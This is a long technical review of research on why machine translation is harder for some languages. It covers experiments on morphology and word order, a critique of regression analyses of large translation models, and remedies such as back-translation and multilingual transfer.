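Bugliarello and colleagues, who measured translation difficulty by how many bits a system saves in predicting the translation when it sees the source, also looked for features of language that predicted this difficulty. Of the features they tested, only the type/token ratio did, not the number of inflectional categories or the average distance between grammatically linked words. This is the most direct evidence on translation, but it comes from 21 mostly related languages, each with about 190,000 sentences. Bisazza, Üstün and Sportel (2021), in *On the Difficulty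 of Translating Free-Order Case-Marking Languages*, consider that sample too small and too uniform to settle the question, and suggest repeating the analysis with different amounts of data.

### Adding case endings to English

Bisazza and colleagues avoided the problem of comparing real languages by altering English. They took English–French sentence pairs from the European Parliament, parsed the English sentences automatically, and rewrote them with different word orders and invented case endings. Case endings mark who does what to whom, so languages that have them can often order their words more freely. The French sentences stayed the same, so the BLEU scores are comparable.

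They trained Transformers, the current standard network design, on 1.9 million, 100,000 and 10,000 sentence pairs. An ordinary test set can hide failures, because a system can often guess from the meaning of the words who did what. They therefore added 7,200 short sentences such as "The president thanks the minister", half of which reverse the roles. They scored the translations of these sentences with RIBES, which compares word order with the reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. In the fixed-order versions below, the verb comes last.

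| English version | BLEU, 1.9M | BLEU, 100K | BLEU, 10K | RIBES, 1.9M | RIBES, 100K | RIBES, 10K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, no endings | 37.9 | 25.3 | 8.8 | 97.2 | 89.8 | 69.5 |
| Fixed order, endings | 37.4 | 24.6 | 8.4 | 97.7 | 86.5 | 64.9 |
| Free order, endings | 37.3 | 24.1 | 7.8 | 98.1 | 84.5 | 57.4 |
| Free order, no endings | 37.5 | 24.6 | 8.5 | 74.1 | 72.9 | 63.1 |

Adding endings to fixed-order English lowered BLEU by less than one point at every data size, whereas cutting the data from 1.9 million pairs to 10,000 lowered it by about 29. On the reversible sentences, the endings did not reduce the score with 1.9 million pairs, but they reduced it by 3.3 points with 100,000 and 4.6 with 10,000. Free word order reduced it by a further 2.0 points with 100,000 pairs and 7.5 with 10,000. With 10,000 pairs, the system did worse on free-order English with endings than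 without them, even though only the endings showed who did what.

The experiment also compared types of morphology. In one version, separate parts of the ending marked case and number, as in agglutinative languages. In others, a single ending such as *-kar* marked both, as in fusional languages. The hardest version had three sets of these endings, one for each of three classes of words. With the full data, all versions scored between 97.5 and 98.1 on the reversible sentences. With 10,000 pairs, the separable endings scored 57.4, the fused ones 54.8 and the three-class system 53.1.

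These languages differed by one change at a time, so this is better evidence of cause than a correlation. But the experiment probably understates the effect of real morphology. The invented system has three cases and two numbers, which make six combinations, compared with 84 for a Turkish noun. Its endings also appear only in the source text, so the network never had to produce them. Repeating part of the experiment with Czech and Dutch as target languages gave similar results.

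Two features of the design could exaggerate the harm. Word order was random, whereas speakers of Russian or Turkish choose it for reasons a network might learn. The vocabulary for the smallest corpus, built with 10,000 BPE merges, may also have been too large, since Sennrich and Zhang had found that about 2,000 tokens worked better on small corpora.

### Eight languages in 56 directions

Ploeger and colleagues used real languages and controlled the comparison more strictly than earlier studies. They extracted 77,941 training lines from European Parliament text, all available in Danish, Dutch, English, Finnish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, with an equal share originally spoken in each. They trained a separate small system for each translation direction, each with a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, and compared source languages only when the target language was the same. The table shows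 chrF scores.

| Into | Best source | From Finnish | From Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 75.1 (Swedish) | 68.1 | 69.8 |
| English | 76.3 (Portuguese) | 69.8 | 69.8 |
| French | 75.8 (Portuguese) | 58.2 | 66.9 |
| Italian | 74.8 (Portuguese) | 68.1 | 62.8 |
| Swedish | 75.2 (Danish) | 68.0 | 67.4 |
| Portuguese | 75.6 (English) | 66.8 | 67.5 |

Finnish is a poor source language for most targets, as the morphological explanation predicts, but Dutch is almost as poor. Over these six targets, Finnish averages 66.5 and Dutch 67.4, although Cotterell and colleagues counted 198 inflectional categories in Finnish and only 26 in Dutch. Ploeger and colleagues suggest that Dutch does poorly because its word order differs more from that of the other languages.

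They also tested whether similarity between languages predicts chrF. Similarity of word order and the proportion of subword tokens that two languages share each had a correlation of 0.63 with chrF. Family relatedness had a correlation of 0.56, and similarity in sound about zero. These correlations pool all 56 directions, even though chrF scores for different target languages aren't strictly comparable. They still suggest that difficulty depends largely on the pair of languages. For example, Swedish is the best source for Danish but not for French or Italian.

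Morphology probably has some effect too. Systems translating into Finnish reached 15 BLEU on the validation set only when English was the source, though that score is harder to reach in Finnish because of how BLEU treats long words. Finnish is the only language in the sample with very complex words and the only one outside the Indo-European family, so the study can't separate the effects of morphology and ancestry. The sample is also small and covers one kind of text. English looked unusually easy, perhaps because interpreters and translators at the Parliament sometimes worked through English.

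### Does counting data properly remove the gap?

The current dispute concerns language models and started with an unusually large comparison, *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* Arnett and Bergen (2024) compared agglutinative languages with fusional ones, which they take to include English, using 1,989 small models in 252 languages, trained on matching numbers of tokens. The models for agglutinative languages had higher perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average number of bits per token. A perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 100 equally likely tokens. The difference remained after they allowed for model size, amount of data and language family.

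They tested three explanations. The first was that tokenisers split agglutinative words in worse places, but the splits matched a chosen morpheme boundary more often in agglutinative languages (66.3%) than in fusional ones (53.3%). The second was that tokenisers use their vocabulary less efficiently in agglutinative languages, which accounted for only a small part of the gap.

The third explanation was the way developers count data. To test this, Arnett and Bergen used newer models whose training text had been scaled by the byte premium, so that every language got roughly the same amount of content. Average perplexity was 143.6 for agglutinative languages and 132.6 for fusional ones, and the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.077). They concluded that a language's morphological type does not make it harder for a model to learn.

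Poelman and colleagues dispute that conclusion on several grounds. The newer models also had different tokenisers, larger vocabularies and a different set of languages, and only three languages appeared in the tests of all three explanations. The byte premium is therefore only one of several changes that could have narrowed the gap. The p-value of 0.077 means that a gap at least this large would appear about once in 13 repetitions if the two groups did not differ. It does not show that there is no gap.

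Arnett and Bergen's original study adds to the doubt. It found that agglutinative languages needed only 3.5% more tokens than fusional ones for the same text. Models trained on equal numbers of tokens would have seen about 3.4% less content in agglutinative languages, or a twentieth of a doubling of the data. On average, that difference looks too small to explain the original gap. The byte premium is large for some scripts, but for Finnish it changes the amount of text by only 6%.

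The test of where tokenisers cut words checks only one boundary per word, usually between the stem and what follows, and ignores unnecessary cuts, so a tokeniser that splits "gathered" into single letters gets a perfect score. When Poelman and colleagues checked words with at least three morphemes, tokenisers found the stem boundary in 71% of Hungarian cases and 37% of Finnish ones, but the boundaries between suffixes in only 44% and 20%. Agglutinative words have more of these later boundaries, so tokenisers could make more errors on them than the original test showed. On a fuller measure, neither type of language consistently scored higher.

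Their broadest objection is that perplexities in different languages aren't comparable, even for translations of the same text. They imagine a Spanish sentence with a perplexity of 20 and two equally good English translations with perplexities of 22 and 18. Whether Spanish looks harder than English depends on which translation is used. If they are right, the objection weakens both the evidence that the gap existed and the evidence that it disappears. It also applies to the earlier studies of language models, though averaging over thousands of sentences should reduce some of the effect of the choice of translation.

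As an alternative, Poelman and colleagues propose counting how many different tokens can follow a given token inside a word. In the parliamentary proceedings, the average was 2.1 for English, 4.6 for Czech and 7.1 for Finnish. They also measured how evenly the possible continuations are spread, and the three agglutinative languages in that sample scored highest. More continuations, spread more evenly, should make the next token harder to predict. They haven't tested whether either measure predicts how well models perform, so this explanation of why agglutinative languages are harder remains a hypothesis.

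### What remains of inherent difficulty

Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*, agree with Arnett and Bergen. They attribute most differences between languages to design choices, such as tokenisers that break up morphemes, budgets that count tokens instead of content, and models in which very different languages compete for the same parameters. They think morphology does harm only in combination with such choices. Their paper is a survey without new experiments, and it relies on Arnett and Bergen for the claim that the effect of morphology fades when data is counted properly, so the problems that Poelman and colleagues found apply to this claim too. Those problems don't affect the evidence from Park and colleagues that better ways of splitting words reduce the effect.

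The best argument that some languages are inherently harder to translate is that when a language has more word forms for the same content, each form is rarer in a given amount of text, whatever the tokeniser does. When Bisazza and colleagues altered English, translation got worse, as expected, even though the content, the amount of data and the model stayed the same. Cotterell and colleagues found a gap even with models that read single characters, so bad token boundaries could not have caused it.

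Some languages also require information that the source doesn't supply. Mielke and colleagues mention languages in which speakers must indicate how they know something, which is optional in English. A system translating from English into such a language has to guess this information, and more training data can't supply it.

Defenders of the design explanation have an answer to each point. The harm to altered English almost vanished with 1.9 million sentence pairs, so the endings made the language slower to learn but didn't set a minimum error rate. Character models avoid splitting words in the wrong places, but making them learn every morpheme from characters is also a design choice. Whether information is missing depends on the language pair and the direction of translation, and the problem also affects languages with simple words. Vietnamese is analytic, but its speakers choose words for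 "I" and "you" according to age and status, and an English sentence often indicates neither. A longer passage or a note about the speakers can supply this information.

Arnett and Bergen add that children learn every type of language, and that adults' attainment does not differ by morphological type. This is weaker support, because children hear speech in situations that help them work out its meaning, while a language model has only text.

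Much of the disagreement is about what "inherent" means. None of these experiments has found a language that is inherently hard in the sense of staying hard with any amount of data and any design. But rich morphology probably does make a language harder in the sense that it needs more data than others to reach the same quality with current methods. The altered-English experiment is the best evidence for this, and it suggests that the effect is much smaller than that of the amount of data. The distinction makes little practical difference for a language with 20,000 sentence pairs, because nobody can give it the two million pairs at which the effect would fade.

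The least tested case is translation into a language with complex words, where the system has to build the word forms itself. Birch and colleagues and Ploeger and colleagues relied on scores that can't be compared across target languages, and Bisazza and colleagues varied only the source language. Bugliarello and colleagues controlled for this, and found that their systems' uncertainty was about 5% higher for Finnish sentences than for those of the average target language. But Finnish is also unrelated to English, and one language isn't enough to tell whether its complex words or its unrelatedness to English mattered.

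IsiZulu and Northern Sotho would be a better test, because they are related and both agglutinative but divide their words differently in writing. A researcher could have translators check 20,000 government sentences in both languages, train systems to translate into each from English with several vocabulary sizes, and ask speakers to mark the errors. If isiZulu did as well as Northern Sotho at its best vocabulary size, the score of 3.33 would be little evidence about the effect of isiZulu morphology.

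## Estimating how much each cause explains in a large model

The controlled experiments on word structure trained small systems from scratch, so the researchers could give every language the same text. People evaluating a translation system usually get a finished model and can't see its training data, but they can score it on many languages and look for properties of those languages that correlate with low scores. Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026) did this for two large models in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*. They found a clearer effect of word order than of word structure, but several features of the method make the size of both effects uncertain.

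### Two models and 364 language pairs

The two models were the 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB-200 and Tower+ 9B, a language model given extra training for translation in 22 languages. Both translated 997 sentences from FLORES+, and the researchers scored the output with chrF++ because learned metrics are unreliable for low-resource languages.

Researchers first correlated the scores of NLLB-200's translations from English into 124 languages with a long list of language properties. Scores were higher for languages with more text in the web corpus GlotCC and lower for languages more distant from English in ancestry, geography or syntax. Only two of eleven measures of complex word structure correlated significantly with the scores. One was the variety of dictionary forms, which reflects compounds and derived words because dictionary forms have no inflectional endings. Many of the eleven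 measures were available for only 33 of the languages, too few to detect a moderate effect.

Two measures of word order had some of the strongest correlations with translation scores. Scores were lower for languages that varied the order of subject and object, and for languages with more head-final phrases, in which the main word comes last. English puts the verb before its object ("read the book") and the preposition before its noun ("after the meal"). Turkish does the opposite, as in *kitabı okudu* (literally "the book read") and *yemekten sonra* ("the meal after").

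Many of these properties occur together, so the researchers used a regression to estimate the effect of each while holding the others fixed. Enough data was available to pair seven source languages (English, Arabic, Dutch, Italian, Turkish, Ukrainian and Vietnamese) with 52 target languages each, which makes 364 pairs. The predictors were

- the source language
- the logarithm of the target language's size in GlotCC, as a stand-in for training data
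- whether the two languages share a script
- their genetic distance, meaning how far apart they are in the language family tree
- the target's type/token ratio, averaged over a moving window
- the target's share of head-final phrases.

Hirak and colleagues used corpus size as a stand-in for the amount of text NLLB-200 was trained on in each language. They tried to work out the actual amount but couldn't, because important details were missing, such as how much machine-translated text Meta had added.

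### How to read the regression

A linear regression predicts each score as a sum, with one coefficient *b* for each predictor *x*:

predicted chrF++ = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ

The software chooses the coefficients that make the squared prediction errors as small as possible. These are the results for NLLB-200:

| Predictor added | Coefficient | F | p | Likelihood ratio | Adjusted R² so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
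| Source language | −3.7 to −10.3 | 9.0 | < 0.001 | – | 0.07 |
| Corpus size | 3.34 | 56.5 | < 0.001 | 59.1 | 0.20 |
| Same script | 5.67 | 26.8 | < 0.001 | 63.6 | 0.33 |
| Genetic distance | −1.24 | 6.2 | 0.01 | 8.8 | 0.34 |
| Type/token ratio | −0.67 | 2.0 | 0.16 | 7.5 | 0.36 |
| Head-final phrases | −2.58 | 27.2 | < 0.001 | 27.1 | 0.40 |

The paper describes its coefficients as standardized, so the 3.34 for corpus size means that chrF++ rises by 3.34 points when the logarithm of corpus size rises by one standard deviation. For a yes/no predictor with the usual coding, the coefficient is the difference in chrF++ between yes and no. The source-language coefficients are differences from English.

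F and p test each predictor with all the others in the regression. F is high if the predictions get much worse without that predictor, and p is the corresponding p-value. The likelihood ratio also compares the regression with and without the predictor, but the only other predictors included are those in the rows above. For a single coefficient, a ratio above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

R² is the share of the variation in scores that the regression accounts for. The adjusted version makes a deduction for the number of coefficients:

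adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) · (n − 1) / (n − p − 1)

The regression has only 11 coefficients (six of them for the source language) for 364 language pairs, so adjusting for the number of coefficients lowers R² only slightly, from 0.42 to 0.40. The whole regression therefore leaves about 60% of the variation in NLLB-200's scores unexplained.

A source language's disadvantage against English depends on its script as well as its own coefficient. Arabic has the smallest penalty of the six source languages other than English, −3.7, and Dutch has the largest, −10.3. But a pair from Arabic into a language with the Latin alphabet also does not get the 5.67 points for a shared script, so its total disadvantage is about 9.3 points, close to that of Dutch. Five of the seven source languages use the Latin alphabet, so "same script" mostly means "the target uses the Latin alphabet". Its coefficient may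 partly reflect advantages that such target languages have whatever the source is.

For Tower+, the researchers added a predictor for whether the developers officially support the target language. The source language explained almost nothing. Adding official support raised the adjusted R² to 0.45, then corpus size raised it to 0.55 and shared script to 0.67. Genetic distance added nothing, while the type/token ratio raised it to 0.69 and head-final phrases to 0.71. Tower+ outperformed NLLB-200 on the vast majority of the languages it supports and did worse on every other target language. Because developers choose which languages to support, much of what the regression explains here reflects a business decision rather than a property of the languages.

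### Shares that depend on the order of entry

The percentages in the last column, such as 13% for corpus size and 4% for head-final order, are not fixed shares of the variation, because they can depend on the order in which predictors enter the model. When two predictors overlap, the variation they both explain counts towards whichever one enters first. *Shapley Decomposition of R-Squared in Machine Learning Models* (2019) calls this a "first come first serve" system.

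Suppose that corpus size alone explains 40% of the variation in some set of scores, head-final order alone explains 20%, and together they explain 45%. The share credited to each depends on which enters the model first, and both orders are arithmetically correct. If corpus size enters first, it gets 40% and head-final order gets 5%, but if head-final order enters first, it gets 20% and corpus size gets 25%.

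The F values make it possible to calculate how much each predictor adds when it enters last:

R² added last = F · q · (1 − R²) / (n − p − 1)

where q is the number of coefficients the predictor uses. For corpus size in NLLB-200, this is 56.5 · 0.58 / 352 = 0.09. The table compares these values with the increases in adjusted R² in the paper's order.

| Predictor | NLLB-200, paper's order | NLLB-200, added last | Tower+, paper's order | Tower+, added last |
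|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source language | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Official support | – | – | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Corpus size | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Same script | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Genetic distance | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Type/token ratio | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Head-final phrases | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Whether Tower+ officially supports a language accounts for 45% or 11% of the variation, depending on when this predictor is added, because supported languages tend to have a lot of text. The share for corpus size depends much less on the order. The "added last" columns sum to only about 0.3 for each model, and the rest of the explained variation can't be assigned to any one predictor.

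For NLLB-200, the type/token ratio is significant in a likelihood-ratio test before head-final order is added, but not in the full regression (p = 0.16). The paper's discussion still lists it among the significant predictors for this model, which is true only before head-final order is added. For Tower+, it is significant in the full regression (p < 0.001), though it adds only one percentage point. So the evidence that complex words hurt translation quality comes only from Tower+, while head-final order matters in both models.

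Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (2026), in *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models*, describe a remedy that dates from 1980. The analyst fits a regression for every possible subset of predictors and averages what each predictor adds over all orders of entry. These averages are Shapley values, named for a game-theory method of dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. In the invented example, corpus size gets (40 + 25) / 2 = 32.5% and head-final order gets (5 + 20) / 2 = 12.5%, which add up to the total of 45%. Six predictors require 2⁶ = 64 regressions, which free packages for the statistics program R can run. Ordinary R² suits this method better than adjusted R², which can fall when a useless predictor is added. But Shapley values are not evidence of cause, because a predictor also gets a share if it is merely correlated with the real cause.

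### Fifty-two languages counted seven times

The regression treats the 364 pairs as independent observations. But a target language's corpus size, type/token ratio and word order are the same whichever language the text is translated from, so each value appears seven times. Treating repeated values as independent is called pseudoreplication (Lazic, 2010, *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*), and it makes effects look more certain than they are.

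If the seven scores for a target language carried no more information than one, the F values for its properties would be about seven times too high. In this worst case, the F value for corpus size in NLLB-200 would drop from 56.5 to 8.1, still clearly above the significance threshold, which would then be about 4. Head-final order would be borderline. Its F value in NLLB-200 would drop from 27.2 to 3.9, just below the threshold, and its F value in Tower+ would drop to 4.2, just above it. The type/token ratio in Tower+ would drop from 12.5 to 1.8, so the effect of word structure there could be an artefact of counting each language seven times. The seven scores do differ, so the true F values are probably somewhere between the original and worst-case ones.

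The 52 languages aren't independent either. Related languages share grammar and much of their history, including the wealth and institutions that produce text. *Linguistic Diversity and Traffic Accidents* (Roberts and Winters, 2013) shows how easily comparisons across cultures find links between unrelated traits, such as the two in its title. Including genetic distance in the regression doesn't solve this, because it measures how closely the source is related to the target, not how closely the targets are related to each other. Grouping languages by family helps somewhat, according to *From Text to Thought*, a paper on using language data in psychology.

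### When the stand-in for data is poor

Controlling for corpus size controls for training data only if corpus size measures training data well. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with simulated figures for ice-cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise on hot days. The two had a correlation of 0.49. It fell to −0.02 when the analysis controlled for the recorded temperature, but only to 0.33 when it controlled for people's ratings of how hot the day felt. In 10,000 repetitions, this false remaining effect was significant 92% of the time. A larger sample makes a significant false effect more likely.

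In the translation study, GlotCC size is an imperfect stand-in for the real amount of training data. GlotCC measures text on the web, while NLLB-200 learned largely from sentence pairs. European languages have large parallel corpora, such as the proceedings of the European Parliament, so they may have had more training data than their web text suggests. If so, some of the advantage of that data would appear as an effect of word order, because most European languages are not head-final.

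Suppose that quality depends only on the true amount of data, and that the regression contains just the stand-in and head-final order. Measured in standard deviations, the false coefficient of head-final order is then

ρδ(1 − α) / (1 − αδ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between true data and quality, δ is the correlation between true data and head-final order, and α is the reliability of the stand-in, meaning the share of its variation that reflects true data. With invented but plausible values of ρ = 0.7 and δ = −0.4, the false coefficient is −0.06 if the reliability is 0.8 and −0.18 if it is 0.4, as for the heat ratings. The coefficient for NLLB-200 is at least 0.21 in size on this scale (the square root of its share of about 0.045). Most of the word-order effect would therefore remain with a good stand-in, but a bad one could account for nearly all of it. Nobody knows how reliable GlotCC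 is for these models. Its correlation with the scores doesn't show that it is reliable, because a mediocre stand-in would also correlate with them.

### When the score itself varies with the language

The regression compares chrF++ scores across target languages, but equal scores don't mean equal quality. *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022) reports that chrF depends on the writing system, for example on whether a script writes mainly consonants. Human raters gave that project's Tigrinya translations very high marks, but its BLEU and chrF scores did not reflect this.

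XQ-MEval found that chrF scores for equally good translations vary between languages with a standard deviation of 7.6% of the mean. At a mean of 50, that is 3.8 points, more than the 2.58 points for head-final order. These differences bias the result if they are related to the predictors, for example if head-final languages tend to use scripts that score low. Otherwise they only add noise. For complex words the bias probably goes the other way, since chrF gives generous partial credit for a long word with a wrong ending. The study may therefore understate the effect of word structure.

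### Adding more facts about each language

A more flexible method can explain more of the variation in scores without showing more about its causes. *No Text Needed* (Lundin, Adelani and colleagues, 2025) predicted chrF scores of GPT-4o's translations between English and about 200 languages, using token counts and each language's resource class (a scale from 0 to 5), region, family, script and name. For translation out of English, a linear regression had an R² of 0.31, while XGBoost, which combines hundreds of small decision trees, reached 0.72.

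Part of that increase may be memorisation. The language's name was among the predictors, so if the researchers tested on a random fifth of the sentences rather than a fifth of the languages, a tree could learn the average score for Yoruba, for example. The two tree-based methods also weight the causes differently. Resource class ranked first in both, but its importance was 0.37 in the first and 0.21 in the second. Tokens per word mattered little in the first method and nearly as much as resource class in the second. Hirak and colleagues found no significant effect of tokens per word in either of their models once the other predictors were in the regression.

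### Searching more widely for a translation

Hirak and colleagues also tested whether some languages need a more thorough search for the best translation. Beam search avoids getting stuck with a bad first choice by keeping the *k* most probable partial translations at every step. They tried *k* = 1, 3, 5 and 7. When NLLB-200 translated from English, roughly half of the 124 target languages did best with *k* = 7.

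They then ran regressions on how much widening the beam from 1 to 7 increased both chrF++ and the probability that the model assigns to its own output.

| | NLLB-200, probability | NLLB-200, chrF++ | Tower+, probability | Tower+, chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More web text in the target language | smaller gain | larger gain | no clear effect | larger gain |
| More head-final phrases | larger gain | no clear effect | larger gain | smaller gain |
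| Higher type/token ratio | larger gain | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Adjusted R² | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The paper suggests that a narrow beam may work particularly badly for languages with complex words and head-final order. NLLB-200's output probabilities support this, but its chrF++ scores don't, and for Tower+, head-final order has the opposite effect on chrF++ scores. A wider beam finds output to which the model assigns a higher probability, which helps only if the model's probabilities are good. They are probably worst for languages with little training text. It makes sense to try several beam widths for each language, since this takes little work, but language type is not yet a good guide to the best width.

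### A checklist for another model

1. If the developer won't disclose the amount of training text per language, use at least two stand-ins, such as web text converted with the byte premium and the number of public sentence pairs, and report how the other coefficients change between them.
2. Write down the predictors before looking at the scores, and include official support if the developer publishes a list of languages.
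3. Calculate the type/token ratio on a larger text than the test set. Poelman and colleagues found FLORES too small for stable results with their own corpus measures and used about 200,000 lines per language instead.
4. Report what each predictor explains when it enters first, when it enters last and on average over all orders.
5. Count target languages, not pairs. Either average the scores for each target before fitting the regression, or use a mixed model, which allows for similarities among scores that share a target language or a language family.
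6. When testing predictions, set aside whole languages, and preferably whole families.
7. Repeat the regression with a second metric, and ask speakers to rate a sample in the languages where the prediction misses by most.
8. Work out how large a false effect a stand-in with a reliability of 0.4 would produce. If an estimated effect of word order or word structure is no larger than that, treat it as unproven.
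9. Use the results to decide what to investigate. Lundin and colleagues warn against withholding translation from speakers of a language because a regression predicts a low score.

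## Choosing a remedy that fits the cause

If the tokeniser cuts a language into fragments, a developer can enlarge or rebalance the vocabulary. A quality filter or a wider search also takes little effort to try. None of these remedies gives the model new information about the language. If the model was trained on too little text in the language, the developer has to add text, borrow from other languages or put help into the prompt. Each of these needs something the language may lack, such as monolingual text, a well-documented relative or a stronger model that already handles it.

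### Back-translation

Back-translation suits a language that has monolingual text but few translations. To improve translation from English into Odia, a language of eastern India, the developer

1. takes a sentence *m* that a person wrote in Odia
2. has the current model translate it into English, which gives a possibly clumsy sentence *ŝ*
3. trains the model to produce *m* from *ŝ*, with the penalty −log P(m | ŝ).

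The model's mistakes appear only in the source sentences, so it learns to write from real Odia. In self-distillation, the model instead trains on its own translations as targets, so it learns to repeat its own mistakes.

Bathla, Singla and Singla (2026), in *Back-Translation Still Matters*, compared these methods with continued pretraining, in which a language model is trained further to predict the next token in text in the new language. They used a LLaMA model with 3 billion parameters, 1,000 sentence pairs, and 40,000 monolingual sentences in each language. They used xCOMET to score the translations out of 100, on text similar to the training data.

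| Training | English → Odia | Odia → English | English → Swahili | Swahili → English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1 | 16.8 | 38.8 | 57.6 |
| 1,000 pairs | 42.1 | 45.2 | 42.1 | 60.1 |
| 10,000 pairs | 64.3 | 61.5 | 57.4 | 66.1 |
| 1,000 pairs + continued pretraining | 58.7 | 57.3 | 46.5 | 67.2 |
| 1,000 pairs + back-translation | 72.6 | 63.0 | 67.2 | 68.6 |

Back-translation with 1,000 pairs beat ordinary training with 10,000. Three annotators who ranked 110 Odia and 110 Sanskrit translations also preferred back-translation, although they saw a version that used less computation by sampling its intermediate translations instead of using beam search. On FLORES sentences, which differ more from the training text, back-translation scored only 44.4 for English–Odia, but ordinary training with 10,000 pairs scored 37.9.

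The method fails if the model can't read the language at all. Without any sentence pairs, back-translation reached 23.1 into Odia, barely above the untrained model. With a hundred pairs, it reached 57.7. Self-distillation did far worse. After three rounds, 99% of the output meant to be Odia contained no Odia script, and most of it was English. xCOMET still gave this output scores of 30 to 42, because it doesn't check which language a translation is in.

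The amount of monolingual text matters less after the first few tens of thousands of sentences. Back-translation with sampled intermediate translations raised the score into Odia from 42.1 to 61.0 with 20,000 monolingual sentences, 66.3 with 40,000 and 67.9 with 80,000. Poor text can make translation worse, as when one web corpus lowered the Odia-to-English score from 45.2 to 41.0.

The size of the gain is a clue to the cause. Across five low-resource languages and two model families, the median gain over training on the 1,000 pairs alone was 44% into the low-resource language and 7% into English, as expected if the models mainly lacked training in writing the language. In Hindi, which Bathla and colleagues included as a well-resourced comparison, back-translation improved the score into the language by 3% for LLaMA, which was already good at Hindi, and by 72% for a Qwen model that wasn't.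 The Amharic score improved by 31% with LLaMA but only reached 19.3, so a large percentage gain can still leave a useless system.

Alastruey and colleagues used back-translation for about 2,000 languages and varied its share of the training tokens. Translation for high-resource languages kept improving up to the highest share tested, 75%. For translation into English from languages with very little data, chrF++ rose from 38.2 to 41.1 at a 20% share but fell back to 39.9 at 75%, probably because the model's translations are worst in these languages.

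### Transfer and interference

A developer can also train one network on many languages, so that a language with little text benefits from what the network learns from the others. Aharoni, Johnson and Firat (2019), in *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, trained a single network to translate TED talks between English and 58 other languages. The languages share all parameters, and a marker at the start of each source sentence names the target language. The table gives BLEU scores for translation into English. The separate systems come from an earlier study of the same data.

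| Source language | Training pairs | Separate system | Shared network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 4,500 | 2.8 | 21.7 |
| Azerbaijani | 5,900 | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Galician | 10,000 | 16.2 | 30.7 |
| Slovak | 61,000 | 24.0 | 29.5 |

Belarusian is close to Russian, and Azerbaijani to Turkish. The Belarusian score rose almost eightfold with the same number of Belarusian pairs, so the main obstacle was that the separate system had too little to learn from, not Belarusian grammar or the quality of those pairs.

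Languages in a shared network can also lower each other's translation quality, an effect researchers call interference. Aharoni and colleagues repeated the experiment with 102 languages and up to a million sentence pairs for each. A network that translated only into English beat separate systems by an average of 2.7 BLEU points over ten languages, but it scored 0.8 points lower on Italian. German scored 38.1 at its best point in training, but 35.1 at the point where the average across languages was highest. For translation out of English, a network trained only in that direction averaged 21.7, while one trained in both directions averaged 20.1, probably because English was the target in half of its training.

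When Meta built NLLB-200 in 2022, many researchers expected quality to fall as the number of languages grew. According to Alastruey and colleagues, Meta avoided this through large-scale data collection, a suitable architecture and changes to the training procedure. It paid translators to translate about 6,000 Wikipedia sentences into each of several dozen languages, creating a seed dataset. It also back-translated monolingual text with both neural and phrase-based systems. A few thousand good sentence pairs can train a model that translates from a language tolerably, and that model can then be used for back-translation.

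Interference remains a problem. For the encoder-decoder version of Omnilingual MT, the developers added training in which the network reads a monolingual sentence and reproduces it. Scores rose for 105 of the 114 languages that received such text, and the average gain across all 114 was 5.2 chrF++ points. The average over all FLORES+ translations rose by only 0.2 points, partly because many of those translations involved none of the 114 languages, but the developers also see signs of interference.

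Most developers now start from a multilingual model and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a small, specific dataset. It is less clear how much a related language helps at this stage. Izmailova, Sorokin and Grashchenkov adapted NLLB-200 to Nivkh, a language of the Russian Far East with no known relatives (*Proceedings for the Ninth Workshop on Technologies for Machine Translation*, LoResMT, 2026). The model had no marker for Nivkh, so they copied another language's marker as a starting point. Copying the marker of any of six languages gave a BLEU score of 18 to 19, compared with 15.4 for a random start, and French worked about as well as Mongolian.

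Carraro, Zevallos and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu*, found that adding Guarani text to the training data for Nheengatu, a language of the Brazilian Amazon in the same family, lowered chrF++ by 0.26, which is within the noise. Macayan and colleagues report that training on Ivatan helped with Tao, a close relative spoken on an island off Taiwan, though the gain was on religious text.

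A closely related language can even cause errors in the output. Khamis found that small language models filled their Tatar with Turkish words. Another LoResMT study tested small models on six minority languages of Italy, including Ligurian. Pretraining and fine-tuning one of the models brought no improvement over simply asking it to translate. Similarity to Italian may therefore not be enough for Ligurian or Ladin.

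### Continued pretraining at scale

The decoder-only Omnilingual models are the best example of what continued pretraining can do for many languages. Starting from LLaMA 3, with the enlarged vocabulary, the developers trained on a mixture of

- monolingual web pages and PDF files, with at most 50,000 documents per language
- the Bible in about 1,600 languages
- dictionaries and existing parallel corpora
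- more than 200 million back-translated sentences that passed a quality filter.

Each monolingual document is preceded by the name of its language, so that the model learns which name belongs to which language. This stage ran for up to 50,000 steps on 256 processors. The model was then fine-tuned on instructions and human translations. Reinforcement learning followed, in which the model generates translations and the training procedure favours those with high chrF++ and MetricX scores.

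| Model | Parameters | chrF++, BOUQuET | chrF++, FLORES+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 | 8 billion | 25.6 | 36.0 |
| LLaMA 3 | 70 billion | 32.9 | 43.2 |
| NLLB-200 | 3 billion | 34.6 | 48.6 |
| Omnilingual MT | 1 billion | 33.5 | not reported |
| Omnilingual MT | 8 billion | 36.7 | 49.4 |

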